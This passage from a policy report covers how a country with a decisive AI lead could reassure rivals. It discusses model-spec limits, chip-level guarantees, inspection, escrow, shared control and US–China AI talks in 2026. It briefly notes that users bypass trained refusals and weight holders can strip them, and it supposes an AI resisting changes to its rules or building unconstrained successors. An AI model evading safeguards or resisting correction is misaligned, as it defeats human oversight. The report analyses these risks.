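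New rules could also frighten the governments they are meant to reassure. If a country suddenly restricted the use of AI-designed weapons, other governments might think it was close to having some. Patell and Guest think that each of these measures probably wouldn't be enough alone, but that several together, along with limits on the AI itself, might be.

### Limits written into the AI

If AI would be used to violate a country's sovereignty, developers could try to make the AI refuse. The simplest step would be to write respect for sovereignty into the model specification. This would send a modest signal even if someone could get around the rule, especially if changing the specification required a public process.

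Patell and Guest also consider foreclosure guarantees, much stronger measures that would make trampling practically impossible. The AI might lack dangerous abilities, such as designing superweapons, or have them but reliably refuse to use them. An outsider certain of such a guarantee would no longer fear being trampled by the leader. However, developers do not know how to make AI refuse reliably, and users often find ways around its training. Anyone with the weights can also remove trained refusals cheaply, so outsiders would have to check that nobody had altered the model since its inspection.

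Even a model that obeyed its limits perfectly might, while helping with ordinary science, make discoveries that others could turn into weapons. It might also help build a successor without the same limits. Developers could require every model to pass its limits on, but this could lock in bad principles as easily as good ones, and an AI that resisted changes to its own rules would be harder to correct if it turned out to be unsafe.

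Limits built into the chips might be harder to remove than limits built into the model. Engineers have proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are devices attached to AI chips to enforce agreed rules about their use. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop, so it might arrive too late. It also wouldn't restrict chips without the devices.

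### What inspectors could see

An inspector would have to confirm that the leader's declared models had the promised limits and that there were no undeclared models. The second task is much larger, because a single hidden data centre could make every other inspection worthless. Outsiders might therefore have to track most of the advanced chips in the country. Patell and Guest say that the technology for checking claims about a model's abilities and behaviour is still at an early stage.

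Inspecting the training and everyday use of the leader's AI could warn outsiders early, but it could not by itself stop the leader. After North Korea expelled its inspectors in December 2002, foreign governments had almost four years to respond before its first nuclear test, though they failed to prevent it. If a leading AI project expelled its inspectors a few weeks before it became dominant, outsiders would learn too late to do much about it that the promise was worthless. Inspection is therefore most reassuring when progress is slow, or when outsiders keep some power of their own.

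### Deposits, locked weapons and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest describe three more speculative devices, which they think the United States would be very unlikely to accept at present. The first is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the leader keeps its promise. A leader could recover the deposit and then attack. To prevent this, the United States might keep many of its AI chips permanently in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked anyone, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

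The deposit would have to be large enough to matter after an economic boom. A trillion dollars is about 3% of the American economy today, but would be 0.3% if AI made the economy ten times larger. Patell and Guest suggest that historical artefacts might hold their value better, because AI cannot make more of them. A dominant country could also take its deposit back by force, unless the host destroyed it first.

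The second device is an "active shield", a weapon that can fire only in response to aggression. In a simpler version, a missile would disable itself on entering a rival's airspace. The locks that prevent unauthorised use of American nuclear weapons are a partial precedent, but they restrain individuals, whereas an active shield would have to restrain the whole government. Outsiders would need to know that an active shield's locks were real and covered most of the arsenal, and that nobody was building unlocked replacements. The owner might also trick its own weapons into detecting an attack that never happened, and an enemy might trick them into missing a real one.

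The third device is automatic degradation, in which an unprovoked attack would shut down something the attacker values, such as the power supply to its military data centres. Patell and Guest compare it to the "snapback" rule in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which would restore United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany triggered the rule in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned a month later, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. Even an automatic penalty may therefore depend on other countries to enforce it. A penalty that needed no other country's help would be risky in a different way, because a false alarm could disarm an innocent country.

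### Giving others a share of control

A government's promise to respect other states' sovereignty is more believable if the government cannot break it alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that rivals would be especially likely to doubt the peaceful purpose of a project that belonged only to the United States. They might fear that one national leader could secretly decide to use advanced AI against them by surprise. A partnership with allies would make a secret decision harder, because officials would have to share and discuss evidence before acting. But requiring unanimous agreement could cause gridlock, and the United States could be outvoted if decisions were made by majority.

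An outsider would need evidence that the votes control the AI. If all the data centres were in the United States, the American government could seize them and ignore the board. The members could divide the digital keys needed to run the model, so that no country could use it without the others. This would not protect China if all the key-holders agreed to act against it, or if the United States had secretly kept an unlocked copy. Giving China a veto would help only if it also held a key.

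Forethought recommends that a multilateral project begin under temporary rules, which its members would have to renegotiate after a set number of years, because it thinks people could design a better permanent arrangement later with help from advanced AI. It would fix each country's share of the votes in the meantime, because otherwise a country might gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. Temporary rules are sensible for members but less reassuring to outsiders, because the renegotiation would come just when the project was strongest. A promise to respect outsiders' sovereignty would therefore have to be exempt from renegotiation.

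### Leaving outsiders some power of their own

Outsiders don't need to trust the leader as much if they can still hurt it. The leader could accept that nuclear-armed rivals will keep a secure deterrent, and not build missile defences or submarine-tracking systems that would threaten it. It could also leave the production of essential chip-making equipment in several countries. Fearon doubts whether AI could defeat a dispersed nuclear arsenal, which suggests that the deterrent might last even without a promise.

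But nobody can inspect a capability that exists only as software. A rival might verify that the United States had not built a new missile shield, yet be unable to tell whether an AI had learned to find the rival's submarines from existing sensor data. Supply-chain leverage is easier to observe because chip factories and lithography plants are large and take years to build. That leverage would fail if the leader stockpiled enough chips or learned to make the equipment itself. Countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a place in the chip supply chain would gain little from either form of leverage.

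### A slower pace

A leader could also slow down, so that outsiders never face a sudden gap in power. Suppose AI would eventually let the leader gain 100 by breaking its promises. If the leader's power grew in ten equal steps, it could gain about 10 by cheating at each step, and outsiders that could still impose a loss of 15 would have a credible way to punish it. A single jump in power would let it gain 100 at once, and might leave nobody able to punish it.

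To trust a slowdown, outsiders would have to verify how much computing power the leader used for AI research and whether AI was doing that research by itself. Counting chips would not reveal new algorithms that made each chip more productive. A slowdown could also fail if another project overtook the leader, or if the leader stored up computing power during the pause and then resumed at full speed. Patell and Guest set this approach aside because it would prevent a decisive advantage from arising, and their paper is about how a country should behave if it has one.

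### Mazarr's proposals for stability

Mazarr expects AI progress to be gradual even if nobody deliberately slows it, partly because superintelligence may need several technical approaches, and partly because fields such as biology and strategic decision-making may be too complex for greater intelligence to bring quick results. He also reports that Chinese experts do not think a moment of profound strategic disadvantage is approaching, and that they care as much about spreading and using AI as about having the best model. If he is right, promises would be much easier to rely on, because neither side would have to trust the other through a sudden transfer of power.

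Under Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium plan, the United States would turn its promise not to attack China's AI progress into a formal doctrine. It would be open about its posture and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it means to subjugate others. The two countries could also cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for promises to solve the problem, and treats them as a base for further measures.

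The plan centres on resilience because Mazarr expects AI-assisted terrorism, cyberattacks and accidents to be a more pressing danger than a rival's sudden bid to control the world. Resilience makes a country safer even if it doesn't believe anyone's promises.

A pledge not to attack a rival's AI programme addresses one of the most dangerous possibilities in RAND's research, a preventive war by a state that wants to keep its monopoly on AGI. Compliance would be easy to verify for missile strikes but hard to verify for covert sabotage. The pledge also does not cover how the leader would use superintelligence if it got there first. Parts of the plan may conflict. Each country would try to learn as much as possible about the other's AI projects while hiding and dispersing its own, so both might end up knowing less.

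### US–China talks since May 2026

The United States and China have started to discuss AI regularly, though mostly to prevent accidents. Their leaders met in Beijing in May 2026, and in September officials from both countries discussed AI during trade consultations, in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as candid and constructive. Xi then visited Washington, where the governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

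*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ slightly. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and said the next exchange would be "by November". China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said "in November". Asked about the American term, China's foreign ministry said it respected the US wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

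The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech on 10 November in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He also said he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met on 19 November. It is unclear whether their discussion counted as the exchange due by November, or whether officials also held a formal session of the dialogue by the end of the month.

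The clearest result of the Shenzhen summit concerned military AI. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's state news agency said Xi had called for the countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would also establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what these would be or how they would apply (WGCU, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). More than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the military agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

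The incident channel is also unfinished. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. One such incident might be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country.

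Such a channel could prevent a mistake like the one some players made in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, when they blamed China for the work of uncontrolled AI. It would do much less to ease the fear of domination. A rule that a person must approve every major attack would not stop a person from ordering one, and none of these announcements covers what either country would do with a decisive lead. Chris McGuire, a former American official, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most current relations allow.

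The United States was also sending a different message. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in other countries. Bessent said after the summit that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chinese officials could reasonably believe that Washington wanted to avoid accidents and still doubt that it would limit its own power.

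### Whether assurances give away too much

Critics can object that a leader should not weaken itself to comfort its adversaries. If it slowed down, shared its methods or kept some of its chips abroad, a rival might overtake it and gain a decisive advantage without having promised anything. A rival could also exaggerate its fears to demand more. Patell and Guest acknowledge that once a country can bind itself, others may press it for promises that go far beyond respecting their sovereignty.

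Patell and Guest reply that restraint is meant to benefit the United States by making a war less likely. The United States would have to give up the ability to trample other countries, but that ability is worth little to a government that does not intend to use it. They point out that during the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep relations stable rather than to maximize its chance of winning a nuclear war.

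The reply is strongest for assurances that require the leader to give up little. Suppose a preventive war would do the leader 300 units of harm, and an assurance would lower the chance of war from 5% to 2%. The assurance would prevent 9 units of harm on average, so the leader should accept it if the money and progress it gave up were worth less than that. If the chance of war fell only from 0.5% to 0.2%, the assurance would prevent 0.9 units. RAND's researchers consider a preventive war unlikely, which makes it harder to justify a long pause solely to reduce the risk of war. The leader would give up much less by adopting public rules against trampling or by including respect for sovereignty in the model specification.

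A leader can also limit the risk of exploitation by making its promises conditional. An active shield would still let it respond to an attack, and it could agree to slow down only if its rivals showed similar restraint. But exceptions make a promise less reassuring. The United States justified its 2025 strikes on Iran partly as helping to defend another country, and Patell and Guest note that a government could justify trampling in the same way. Yet without such an exception, American allies might worry that the United States would not defend them.

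### Openness against secrecy

Outsiders who want to check a promise need some of the same information that a thief or saboteur would want. To learn whether a model would refuse to design a weapon, they might need to study how its developers trained it, which would also help a thief copy it. Inspectors might also need a list of every large data centre, which would help a saboteur choose targets.

Inspection can therefore make theft more attractive even if it makes the leader's promise more believable. Suppose inspection raises belief in the promise from 0.2 to 0.8. If nothing else changed, the gain from theft would fall from 7.2 to 4.5. But if inspectors also learned enough to raise the chance that theft prevents domination from 0.3 to 0.5, the gain would be 0.5 × 0.3 × 50 = 7.5, slightly above the original 7.2. If that chance rose only to 0.4, the gain would be 6, and inspection would still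 make theft less attractive.

The leader could reduce leaks by letting inspectors check a claim without seeing everything behind it. They might run agreed tests on a closed computer at the leader's site and take away only the results. A digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the weights, could later show whether the leader was still using the same model, without revealing the weights. Inspectors from a neutral country might reassure both sides more than inspectors sent by a rival. None of these checks would reveal a second model in a hidden data centre, so inspectors would have to look for one by tracking chips and electricity.

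The leader could also publish information that helps outsiders judge its intentions but is of little use to a competitor, such as the rules its AI has to follow, which officials can change them, and the laws on the use of force. This would exclude training methods and weights. The testing methods that Bessent expects to exchange with China are in between, because a test of whether a model can design a weapon may also show other developers how to build a model that can.
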